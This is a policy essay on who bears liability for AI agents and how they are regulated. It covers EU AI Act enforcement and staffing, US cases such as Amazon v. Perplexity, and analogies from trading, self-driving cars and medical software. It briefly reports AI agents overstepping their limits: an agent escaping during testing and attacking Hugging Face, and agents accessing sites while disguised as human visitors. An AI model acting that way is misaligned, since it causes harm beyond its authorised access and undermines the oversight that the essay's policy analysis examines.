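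Calo doubts that American courts would impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. The economic objection to strict liability is that if an agent saves other people a lot of money but earns its developer little, making the developer pay for every accident could keep a valuable product off the market. This concern is reasonable for medical research but less persuasive for an agent that deletes invoices, since the bookkeeping firm receives most of the benefit and could pay more for the agent.

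Strict liability also fails when the company can't pay. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells an agent that has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 million loss. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, so a safeguard that costs $50,000 a year and removes the risk is worth buying. But the start-up can't lose more than $2 million, so its own expected loss is only $2,000 a year, and it has little financial reason to buy the safeguard.

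Compulsory insurance could correct this, as it does to some extent for drivers. An insurer that covered the full $100 million would charge more than $100,000 a year without the safeguard and much less with it, so buying the safeguard would save the start-up money. The insurer could also require logs, permission limits and offline copies before covering an agent.

However, insurers need to estimate the probability of a loss, and they have decades of data on car accidents and very little on agents. Some have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general business liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for almost any use of AI, intended for policies that cover professional mistakes and the decisions of company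 directors. The bookkeeping firm might not be covered even without these clauses, because standard general liability policies in America already exclude the loss of electronic data. It would need separate cyber or professional cover, and would have to check that policy for an AI exclusion too.

Insurers also worry that a single fault could lead to many claims at once. Car accidents mostly happen one at a time, but thousands of companies may use the same model. If a faulty update caused agents at 10,000 bookkeeping clients to delete $60,000 worth of records each, the losses would reach $600 million in a day. If insurers refused to cover agents, a law requiring insurance would in effect ban agents.

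Governments have previously spread the largest losses across an industry. American nuclear operators must each buy private insurance and contribute to a common fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Large AI laboratories could probably afford a similar arrangement, but a three-person company that builds agents could not, so legislators would have to decide whether the laboratory whose model it uses should pay on its behalf.

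## Who enforces the rules and with what resources

A victim who sues needs evidence, money for lawyers and a defendant that can pay. Public authorities can act without a lawsuit by demanding a company's files or ordering a faulty agent off the market. In the EU, national market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems. Many are regulators that already check whether products on sale are safe and legal. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models.

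The July 2026 amendment also put the AI Office in charge of some systems. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these are systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms or search engines. For a hiring agent, the division looks like this:

| Who makes the agent | Who supervises it |
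|---|---|
| A software company, using another company's model | A national authority for the agent, the AI Office for the model |
| An AI laboratory, using its own model | The AI Office for both |
| A software company, using a model that it has heavily retrained | Uncertain |

A company that becomes a model provider by retraining a model would arguably have made both the model and the agent, so supervision would move from its national authority to the European Commission. It is similarly unclear who would supervise an agent that switches between its maker's own model and a competitor's.

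### From a complaint to a recall or fine

Suppose that in March 2028 a job applicant in Germany suspects that a retailer's AI hiring agent rejected her because it misread the dates on her CV. The retailer bought the agent from a software company, which built it on an AI lab's model.

1. She complains to the Bundesnetzagentur, which also regulates telecoms and energy. It became Germany's market surveillance authority and complaints point for the Act on 29 July 2026, as the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) announced. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, according to the unofficial copy of Article 85 on Springlex (2024), but the article does not promise her an investigation.
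2. The authority asks the software company for its documentation and test data, and the retailer for its logs.
3. If the agent poses a risk and breaks the rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days. Recalling software mostly means cutting off access, and the authority can ask other companies to block the connection through which customers reach the agent.
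4. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban the agent in Germany and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the other countries must restrict it too.
5. The authority can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the limit is the lower of the two.

None of these steps compensates the applicant, and the AI Act gives her no right to sue. She could still sue under data protection or discrimination law, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that enforcing the AI Act is left almost entirely to the authorities.

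If the laboratory had sold the agent itself, the applicant would complain to the AI Office instead. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* requires her name, the country and a detailed description of the alleged breach. It does not accept complaints about model providers' duties. If the fault lay in the model, only the software company could complain formally, because it builds on the model. An applicant who has seen only a rejection email can hardly know who sold the agent or whether the model was at fault, but the AI Office can pass a misdirected complaint to a national authority if she agrees.

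She may also struggle to find the right national body. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 72 bodies with duties under the Act in the 27 EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Two thirds of these countries divide the work among existing regulators, such as those for finance and data protection.

Many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for appointing authorities to enforce the AI Act. The Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March 2026, according to *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026). By 17 June, nine countries had appointed both kinds of authority that the Act requires, 12 had made partial progress and six had appointed none, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. In September, Cabas Arráiz found that only Bulgaria and Iceland still lacked a defined structure.

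### The powers that authorities already have

| Power | National authority, over AI systems | AI Office, over general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain information | Full documentation and data sets | Documents and information |
| Examine the technology | Test the system and, under certain conditions, read its source code | Get access to the model and evaluate it |
| Visit a company | Enter business premises and inspect them unannounced | Needs national authorities for physical coercion |
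| Stop the harm | Require corrections, withdrawal or recall | Require corrections, restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Punish | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of high-risk duties | The same limits |

Most of these powers come from older EU law on market surveillance, so national authorities can use them against any product. The AI Office could not investigate or fine model providers until 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

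The authorities seem to have enough legal power over the systems and models that the Act covers, but using it is harder. An inspector who reads the hiring agent's source code may learn little, because much of the agent's behaviour comes from the laboratory's model. The authority needs engineers who can run thousands of test applications through the agent to find out whether it misreads dates.

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent model providers formal requests for information, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their safety incidents, including how many had occurred, where they had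 affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

It is unclear how far the Commission could go beyond asking questions about the Hugging Face break-in. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that the Act's exemption for testing before release makes it unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case.

### Staff and pay

The AI Office has grown quickly. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) put its staff at about 85 in December 2024, with about 30 working on the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues give 125 for late 2025. A Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gave the July 2026 figures.

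| Date | Whole AI Office | Regulation and safety units |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 people working on the Act |
| Late 2025 | 125 | No separate figure |
| July 2026 | 145 | 72 (34 in regulation and compliance, 38 in AI safety) |
| 2027, if the EU budget allows | 183 | 110 |

The last row assumes that all 38 posts the Commission proposed go to these two units, as Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* suggests.

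The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 working on the Act as a whole. If every new post went to the safety unit, it would still have only 76. The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

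Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR, which employs 30 people and works almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most capable models. The AI Office's safety unit is now slightly larger than METR, but it must also cover subjects like biological weapons and harmful manipulation.

Pay makes it harder to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues compared annual base pay for technical specialists, converted into dollars.

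| Employer | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000–109,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | $241,000–422,000, with some roles above $724,000 |

EU officials pay a separate EU tax instead of national income tax on their salaries, and many receive allowances, so the gap in take-home pay is probably smaller than the gap in the table. But the company figures leave out shares, which can be worth a great deal. The comparison with Britain is the most informative because the UK institute is also a public body and its lowest salary is higher than the AI Office's highest.

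The AI Office has hired specialists despite low pay. Henna Virkkunen, the EU technology chief, says most of its safety unit has a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity (quoted in Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). But recruitment is slow, partly because of the Commission's rigid employment rules and pressure to balance nationalities. The AI Office also needs a lot of computing power to test the most capable models, and the Act does not specify where that should come from. The UK institute has priority access to national supercomputers.

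National authorities will supervise most hiring agents, and some will have even fewer specialists. A German draft law from September 2025 proposed the equivalent of 100 full-time staff for the national body, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. A bill published by the Bundestag gives the Bundesnetzagentur 33.2 specialist posts and 9.8 support posts. If thoroughly investigating one agent took three specialists six months, 33 specialists could complete 22 investigations a year, provided they did nothing else. They will also have to answer companies' questions and run a regulatory sandbox.

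### Reliance on companies' own rules and reports

The authorities have so few inspectors that they depend on companies to interpret the rules and report honestly. Companies also help write the detailed rules, since they supply most of the members of the European committee that drafts the AI standards. Universities and civil society groups may join, but many lack the money or do not know that they can. There is good reason to involve companies, because their engineers understand the technology, but companies also have an interest in rules that are cheap to follow. If the committee fails to produce standards, the Commission can issue binding specifications of its own.

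More than a thousand participants contributed to the Code of Practice over nine months, and independent experts chaired the work. Near the end, critics complained that several American model providers had privileged access to the drafting. The finished code often lets a company choose the measures it considers "appropriate" and explain its choice. Two laboratories could therefore test the same kind of agent very differently and both claim to comply. The AI Office would need its own experts to decide whether either was wrong.

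Gardhouse and colleagues count 24 signatories to the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral have also signed, while Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has refused to sign, but it was reportedly among the companies that received the AI Office's August requests for information, according to an interview by Jahangir.

In November 2026 several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check those declarations, for example by verifying how much computation a company used or repeating its safety tests. They also urged the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

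Enforcement would take political will as well as staff. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences. Chloé Touzet of the French non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably shape how the rules are enforced for years. She wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies that make the most capable models. That is sensible for a unit of 38 people, but it would leave most agents to the national authorities.

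### Enforcement in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2025 it completed a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The company paid $193,000 and had to stop making such claims without evidence. But the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first breach of the general ban, and its priorities change with its leadership. In December 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against the AI writing service Rytr, citing the Trump administration's AI policy.

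State attorneys general can enforce similar consumer protection laws, and California is using one in its suit against OpenAI. Massachusetts did not need an AI statute to reach a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with the student lender Earnest over claims that its automated lending model disadvantaged some applicants. California's attorney general can also enforce SB 53, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

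These general laws apply to what a company or its software does, so they cover a coding agent even if nobody classified it as high-risk. The law firm Baker McKenzie similarly says that agents bring AI under laws written to govern actions, including contract and computer-access laws. Private companies can also sue under some of these laws. Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's browser agent had entered customers' accounts while disguised as a human visitor. A federal court ordered Perplexity to stop, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

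A June 2026 executive order told the Justice Department to prioritise prosecutions for AI-enabled hacking, including the use of agents to obtain data unlawfully. The order is aimed at people who use agents to commit crimes. A laboratory whose agent escaped by accident would be much harder to prosecute, because federal hacking law generally requires intent.

The White House wants a single federal policy to replace the states' AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a federal law to override many state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. As of early December 2026, the California, New York and Illinois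 laws on frontier developers still stand.

### Whether more money would be enough

More money for enforcement would help most with agents whose mistakes are well recorded and can still be corrected. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that intermittent oversight gives regulators the tools to monitor agents and intervene when necessary. Whether it is enough for the hiring agent depends on what an inspector examines.

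Suppose the agent misreads CVs for three weeks of the year before somebody notices and fixes the fault. An inspector who watches it on one random day has about a 6% chance of seeing the problem. Twelve random days would cost twelve times as much and raise the chance to only about 51%. But because logs must be kept for at least six months, two inspections a year could cover every decision the agent made. The authority would need detailed logs, and enough staff and software to read them. It could then order the company to fix the agent and press the retailer to reconsider the rejected applicants, though some of the jobs would be gone.

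The same inspections would do little about an agent that causes serious damage within hours. A regulator that relied on periodic reports would have learned about the three-day attack on Hugging Face only after it ended, even with ten times the staff. It could have acted on OpenAI's earlier warnings only if the company had passed them on.

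## Older rules for machines that act without a person

Some regulators already deal with machines that can do damage within hours, too quickly for twice-yearly inspections to prevent it. American and European financial authorities have rules for trading software that can lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a single morning. Legislators have also written rules for programs that make contracts, self-driving cars and medical software that changes after release. Banks have followed guidance on their statistical models since 2011. Most of these rules are older than today's AI agents, and some have a record of successes and failures.

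### Contracts made by software

A contract normally requires two parties to agree, so when companies began letting computers place and accept orders, lawyers doubted whether a contract existed if no person had seen the order. Two American statutes resolved this doubt: the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that every state except New York has adopted, and the E-SIGN Act of 2000, its federal counterpart.

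The federal and state laws both define an "electronic agent" as a program that somebody uses to start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it at the time. Baker McKenzie thinks the federal definition is broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the state law, two programs can make a binding contract with each other even if no human knew about it. The state law's official commentary from 1999 calls such a program a tool and makes its user responsible for the results. The commentary also anticipates that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and it leaves courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

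The statutes therefore prevent a company from escaping a contract merely because software made it. They provide much less guidance on mistakes. Suppose a café owner tells a shopping agent to order her usual 40 kilograms of coffee beans at $20 a kilogram, and the agent orders 400, so she owes $8,000 instead of $800.

The state law lets an individual cancel after making an error with a seller's program, if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The café owner would probably fail on both points, because her agent made the error and the seller's website showed a confirmation page, which the agent clicked. She would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which would usually let her cancel only if the seller had reason to know about the mistake or if enforcing the order would be grossly unfair. A human sales clerk might question an order ten times the usual size, but if the seller's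 software accepts it in a second, nobody at the seller has noticed anything.

She could also argue that the agent had no authority to buy so much. The E-SIGN Act binds her only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to her, and it leaves courts to decide when it is. But a seller can normally rely on authority that a buyer appears to have given. The owner gave the agent her account and payment card, so I think most courts would make her pay.

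Singapore's highest court has ruled on mistaken trades between two programs. In 2017 a fault at the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led to trades with a program owned by the trading firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and in 2020 the court held that it had no right to do so. Both programs had only followed their instructions, so the court asked what B2C2's programmer had known and believed when he wrote the relevant part of the program. That question does not help with the café owner's agent, because nobody wrote a rule about how many beans it should buy.

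### Whether a user's permission lets an agent into a website

The seller may not want the agent on its site at all. In Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the agent is an assistant built into Perplexity's browser, Comet. On 9 March 2026, the district court ordered Perplexity to stop. The court thought Perplexity probably needed Amazon's authorisation, whatever the customers had permitted, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

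The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order on 4 August and sent the case back to the district court. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how hacking law applies to such agents. The main statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges held that "whoever" means a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person", so the customer was the one who had accessed Amazon's computers.

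This reasoning depends on how Comet works, which Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes in detail:

1. The customer's own computer loads the Amazon page.
2. The assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the page.
4. The browser on the customer's computer carries them out.

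Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Cooley notes that the outcome might differ if they did, or if the company exercised more control over its agent. OpenAI's Operator, for example, ran its browser on OpenAI's own computers. A court might decide that OpenAI had accessed the store's website and Perplexity had not, even if the customer gave both agents the same instruction and received the same coffee.

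The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under the hacking statutes. The court therefore did not quite decide whether a customer's permission is enough. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026). They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and a footnote preserved Amazon's right to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks where this leaves users, since Amazon might be able to sue them if they are the ones who enter the site.

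The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and Amazon turned to contract law. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent. Amazon told Muse's users in a pop-up that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use a password without seeing it.

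For now, a shopper's permission can protect the maker of an agent like Comet from liability under the hacking statutes in the western states, but it does not require the shop to give the agent access.

### Trading software

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had copied new code to only seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. On the eighth, the new orders set off an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. It kept sending orders because it did not register that the market had already filled them. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

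Knight's systems had sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The company had no written procedure for such an emergency. Its staff first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made those servers malfunction too.

The Market Access Rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds preset credit or capital limits, or if its price or size looks like a mistake. The broker itself must control these limits, even when a customer's software generates the orders, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year.

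Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to any software that could enforce it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion, more than 3,000 times the limit. The SEC fined it $12 million in 2013, in the first case under the rule. By then a competitor had taken over the company.

The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a check on individual orders would have passed nearly all of them. Only a limit on the total would have stopped the software. The same applies to an AI agent that sends 400 letters or deletes 10,000 files one at a time.

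The EU's rules, in force since January 2018, are more detailed. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its software away from live markets and limit the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. It must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders, and its monitoring must generate alerts within five seconds of a relevant event. Firms also record which algorithm made each trading decision. The American rule does not explicitly require a kill switch, though exchanges offer them.

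In May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The trader was able to dismiss a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million.

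The automatic blocks worked far better than the warnings, but they still let through more than 3,000 times the amount the trader had intended, because the bank had set some of its limits too high and had no block on the size of the whole order. A company that sets limits for an AI agent could easily make the same mistakes.

These controls measure the software's output in dollars and shares, so they work even if nobody understands why it makes a trade. They apply equally to a simple program from 2012 and to an AI agent today.

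### Cars without drivers

Traffic law is written for cars with human drivers. If a car drives itself while its only occupant reads in the back seat, fining that person would do little to improve the driving.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility to a company. Before a car may drive itself on a road, the government must authorise it, and a company must register as the "authorised self-driving entity" responsible for how it drives. The company must show that it is of good repute, has enough money and can do the job competently. The car must be able to travel legally and at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver, without anyone watching it. Each authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself, such as on motorways in dry weather.

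While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. That immunity ends if they fail to respond after the car asks them to take over and gives them enough time. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance. A licensed operator must oversee any journey without someone in charge inside the car.

Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) describes the manufacturer or software developer as directly liable for offences that result from the way the car drives. In practice the Act relies mainly on regulatory penalties. The government can order the company to correct the fault, fine it, or suspend the authorisation, and withholding safety information is a crime. An older law from 2018 deals with compensation. The car's insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so the victim doesn't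 have to work out which company wrote the faulty code.

Nobody knows yet how well the Act will work. The government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027.

American states have more experience because companies already run thousands of driverless cars there. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn in front of them at a drink-driving checkpoint. They could not issue a ticket because California's rules for moving offences required a human driver. Driverless cars could already get parking tickets, because officers attach those to the car, and Waymo received 589 in San Francisco in 2024.

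States have solved the problem in different ways:

| State | Rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Since 2017, the owner of the automated driving system counts as the car's operator for traffic law | Police can cite the owner, which can be a company |
| California | Since July 2026, police can send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance | The state's motor vehicle department investigates and can restrict or suspend the company's permit |

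California's notice carries no fine of its own, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would mean little to Waymo. Its permit matters much more, as the case of its competitor Cruise showed.

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its designers intended after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, citing safety and misrepresentation. It said Cruise had not initially shown it the video of the car dragging her. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road nationwide, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

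The department could act quickly because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The accident also shows that a safe stop is hard to define, even for a machine that does only one thing. During a power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests to remote staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. So many requests arrived at once that replies were slow, and some of the waiting cars blocked junctions.

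### Medical software that changes after approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks many medical devices before companies can sell them, including software that reads scans. A company that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply again, which usually takes months. This rule works for hip implants, but it discourages software companies from retraining their models, even when that would help patients.

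In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve a device and future changes to it together. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" that describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. It can release an update without a new application only if the update follows the plan. The manufacturer remains responsible throughout.

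Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Under its plan, the company will retrain the model every year on scans from more hospitals, and will release the new version only if tests show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of strokes. In a test on scans from 200 patients who had a stroke, the new version detects 190, or 95%. The lower end of the confidence interval is about 91%, so the update passes. If it had detected only 184, or 92%, the lower end would have been about 87%, and the company would have had to keep the old version.

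The EU AI Act has a similar exception to its rule on substantial modifications. The FDA's guidance is stricter about what belongs in a plan. It recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. Updates also generally have to stay within the device's intended use, so a company could not use the stroke plan to add tumour detection.

This is possible for the stroke software because doctors can establish whether each patient had a stroke, so the test has correct answers, and because the manufacturer controls the retraining. The builder of a general office agent often has neither advantage. An outside laboratory may replace the underlying model, and the agent may do 50 kinds of work. With 200 test cases for each kind, every new model would require 10,000 cases, many without a correct answer.

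Pre-approved change plans could still cover the parts of an agent's job that do have correct answers, such as reading dates on CVs.

### Bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate their own possible losses. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives after adopting a new risk model that contained a spreadsheet error. A formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility it calculated.

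American guidance on the risks of using models dated from 2011. It told banks to keep a list of their models, have each one checked by people who had not built it, and monitor its results. Banks were responsible even for models they had bought.

Three federal agencies replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The new version leaves out generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

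This is a weak reason by itself, since banks arguably need guidance most for technology that is new and changing. A better reason is that the guidance defines a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates. Banks can't check an agent that answers customers and moves money as they would check such estimates, and guidance that suggested they could might give them false confidence.

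The exclusion also changes less than it appears to. The new guidance is not enforceable even for the models it covers, and the agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks must still choose suitable controls for the excluded AI under their broader risk management, as the consultancy Management Solutions points out. The agencies promised to ask banks for information about their use of generative and agentic AI "in the near future", but in July the request was still only planned, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

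State bank regulators moved sooner. In September their umbrella group, whose members supervise about 79% of American banks, published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners can use to inspect AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). The same month, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reported that state attorneys general want Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies. By October banking regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

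The OCC's website now also has a framework for bank examiners on what it calls "Super Intelligence", which includes agents. OCC (2026) lists a defined purpose and permitted use for each system, human controls, testing, and records that an auditor can follow. It describes its controls and risk tiers as illustrative, so they look more like a starting point than binding limits.

If a bank uses an AI agent to buy shares, the model guidance does not cover the agent, but the Market Access Rule covers every order the agent sends through a broker. Because the SEC regulated the order, it did not have to decide what kind of software had produced it. The model guidance applies only to certain kinds of software, so the agencies had to decide whether to include agents.

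### Which conditions hold for general-purpose agents

Apart from contract law, which mostly decides who pays, these regimes depend on four conditions. Somebody must be responsible, the task must have limits, there must be records, and somebody must be able to stop the machine.

| Regime | Who is responsible | What limits the task | Main records | How to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic contracts | The person who uses the program | Nothing in the statutes | The order and confirmation | No special procedure |
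| Trading | The broker or trading firm | Limits on price, size and total exposure | Orders, held by both the firm and the exchange | Block new orders and cancel open ones |
| Driving in the UK | The authorised self-driving entity | Approved places and circumstances | Data from the car | The car hands over or stops, or the government suspends its authorisation |
| Medical software | The manufacturer | Intended use and a list of approved changes | Tests of each update | Keep or restore the old version, or recall the device |
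| Bank models | The bank | The bank's stated use for each model | List of models and independent checks | Restrict or withdraw the model |

Legislators could fairly easily designate a responsible firm for general-purpose agents, but they would have to choose between two traditions. Contract law treats software as a tool and holds its user responsible, as the Ninth Circuit did under hacking law, while the UK's law on self-driving cars protects the user and holds the company behind the machine responsible.

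Interface proposes to combine them by sorting agents into five levels of autonomy. Liability would stay largely with the user at the lowest levels and shift towards developers as the user lost control. The principle is fair, but the levels would be hard to apply to a general agent. The café owner might approve every step of a tax return in the morning and let the same agent order coffee alone in the afternoon. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, suggest basing legal duties instead on an organisation's decision to let an agent act without prior human review. This works for a bank or a retailer, but it would be harsher on a consumer who cannot judge how reliable the agent is.

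The British approach also depends on limits on how the machine is used. A company can reasonably accept responsibility for everything its car does on a dry motorway because it has tested the car there and can keep it off other roads. The developer of a general agent would be accepting responsibility for any task its customers gave it, from ordering coffee to filing tax returns. If the law imposed that responsibility anyway, many developers would probably restrict what their agents can do.

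**A bounded task.** General-purpose agents fail this condition more clearly than the others, since customers buy them to do many different things. Companies can still limit agents' actions, as brokers do. A spending cap of $1,000 a day would stop the order for 400 kilograms of coffee and allow the usual one. Limits on how many files an agent deletes or emails it sends could work the same way, as long as they cover totals as well as single actions.

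But the cap, like a limit on letters, would not catch an agent that stayed under it and bought 40 kilograms of the wrong coffee. Trading losses can be added up in dollars, but no single number measures the combined harm of a false promise, an unfair ranking and a leaked document.

**Records.** General-purpose agents can meet this condition because computers can log every step the agents take. Stock exchanges also keep a second set of records that the trading firm cannot alter, which most agents lack. Companies whose websites an agent uses often have records too, but usually nobody has to keep them in a compatible form or compare them. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection in their incident only after comparing records.

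**A way to stop.** A kill function cancels orders that the market has not yet filled. It can't reverse completed trades, and Knight still had to sell its unwanted shares at a loss. Stopping a housing agent likewise can't recall letters it has already sent. Trading firms rely first on blocking orders before they leave the firm.

A whole fleet or firm is easier to stop when it needs permission to operate. California could suspend Cruise's permit, and an exchange can disconnect a broker. A general-purpose agent usually needs no permit to use the web, and after the Ninth Circuit's ruling a website may have to rely on its terms of service and on blocking agents itself. Amazon managed to block Muse, although Amazon says the agent does not identify itself. A shop with three employees would have much more trouble telling that a customer was an agent, let alone whose agent it was.

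## Proposals to identify and supervise agents while they run

Several proposals would let a shop find out whose agent placed an order, and let companies and authorities check on agents continuously instead of once or twice a year. Kolt wants infrastructure that would support visibility into what agents do, liability for harm, and inclusivity, meaning that an agent should respect the interests of people other than its user. Liability depends heavily on visibility, because a shop that receives a fraudulent order can't sue the owner of an agent it can't trace.

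In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan, Ezell and colleagues examined identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to get this information. They presented these as options for further research and did not call for governments to require them immediately. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which Chan also led, adds systems for repairing harm. Chan and colleagues expect such infrastructure to become as indispensable to agents as HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites, is to the internet.

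### A fraudulent purchase

An agent identifier is data that shows the recipient of a message that an agent sent it, and perhaps which one. In a web request, it could be an extra line in the header, which already identifies the sender's browser. The company that runs the agent keeps a matching record, which Chan and colleagues call an agent card. It might list the user, the agent's tools and permissions, and any previous incidents.

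Suppose a thief opens an account with a company that provides AI agents and has an agent use a stolen card number to buy a $900 camera for delivery to a parcel locker. Three weeks later the cardholder complains, and the bank takes the money back from the shop.

| Stage | Without an identifier | With an identifier |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives | The shop sees a name, a card number and the internet address of a rented computer | The shop also records the agent company's name and the agent's number |
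| The shop looks for the agent | It gives the address to the police, who ask the cloud company who rented the computer | It sends the number to the agent company |
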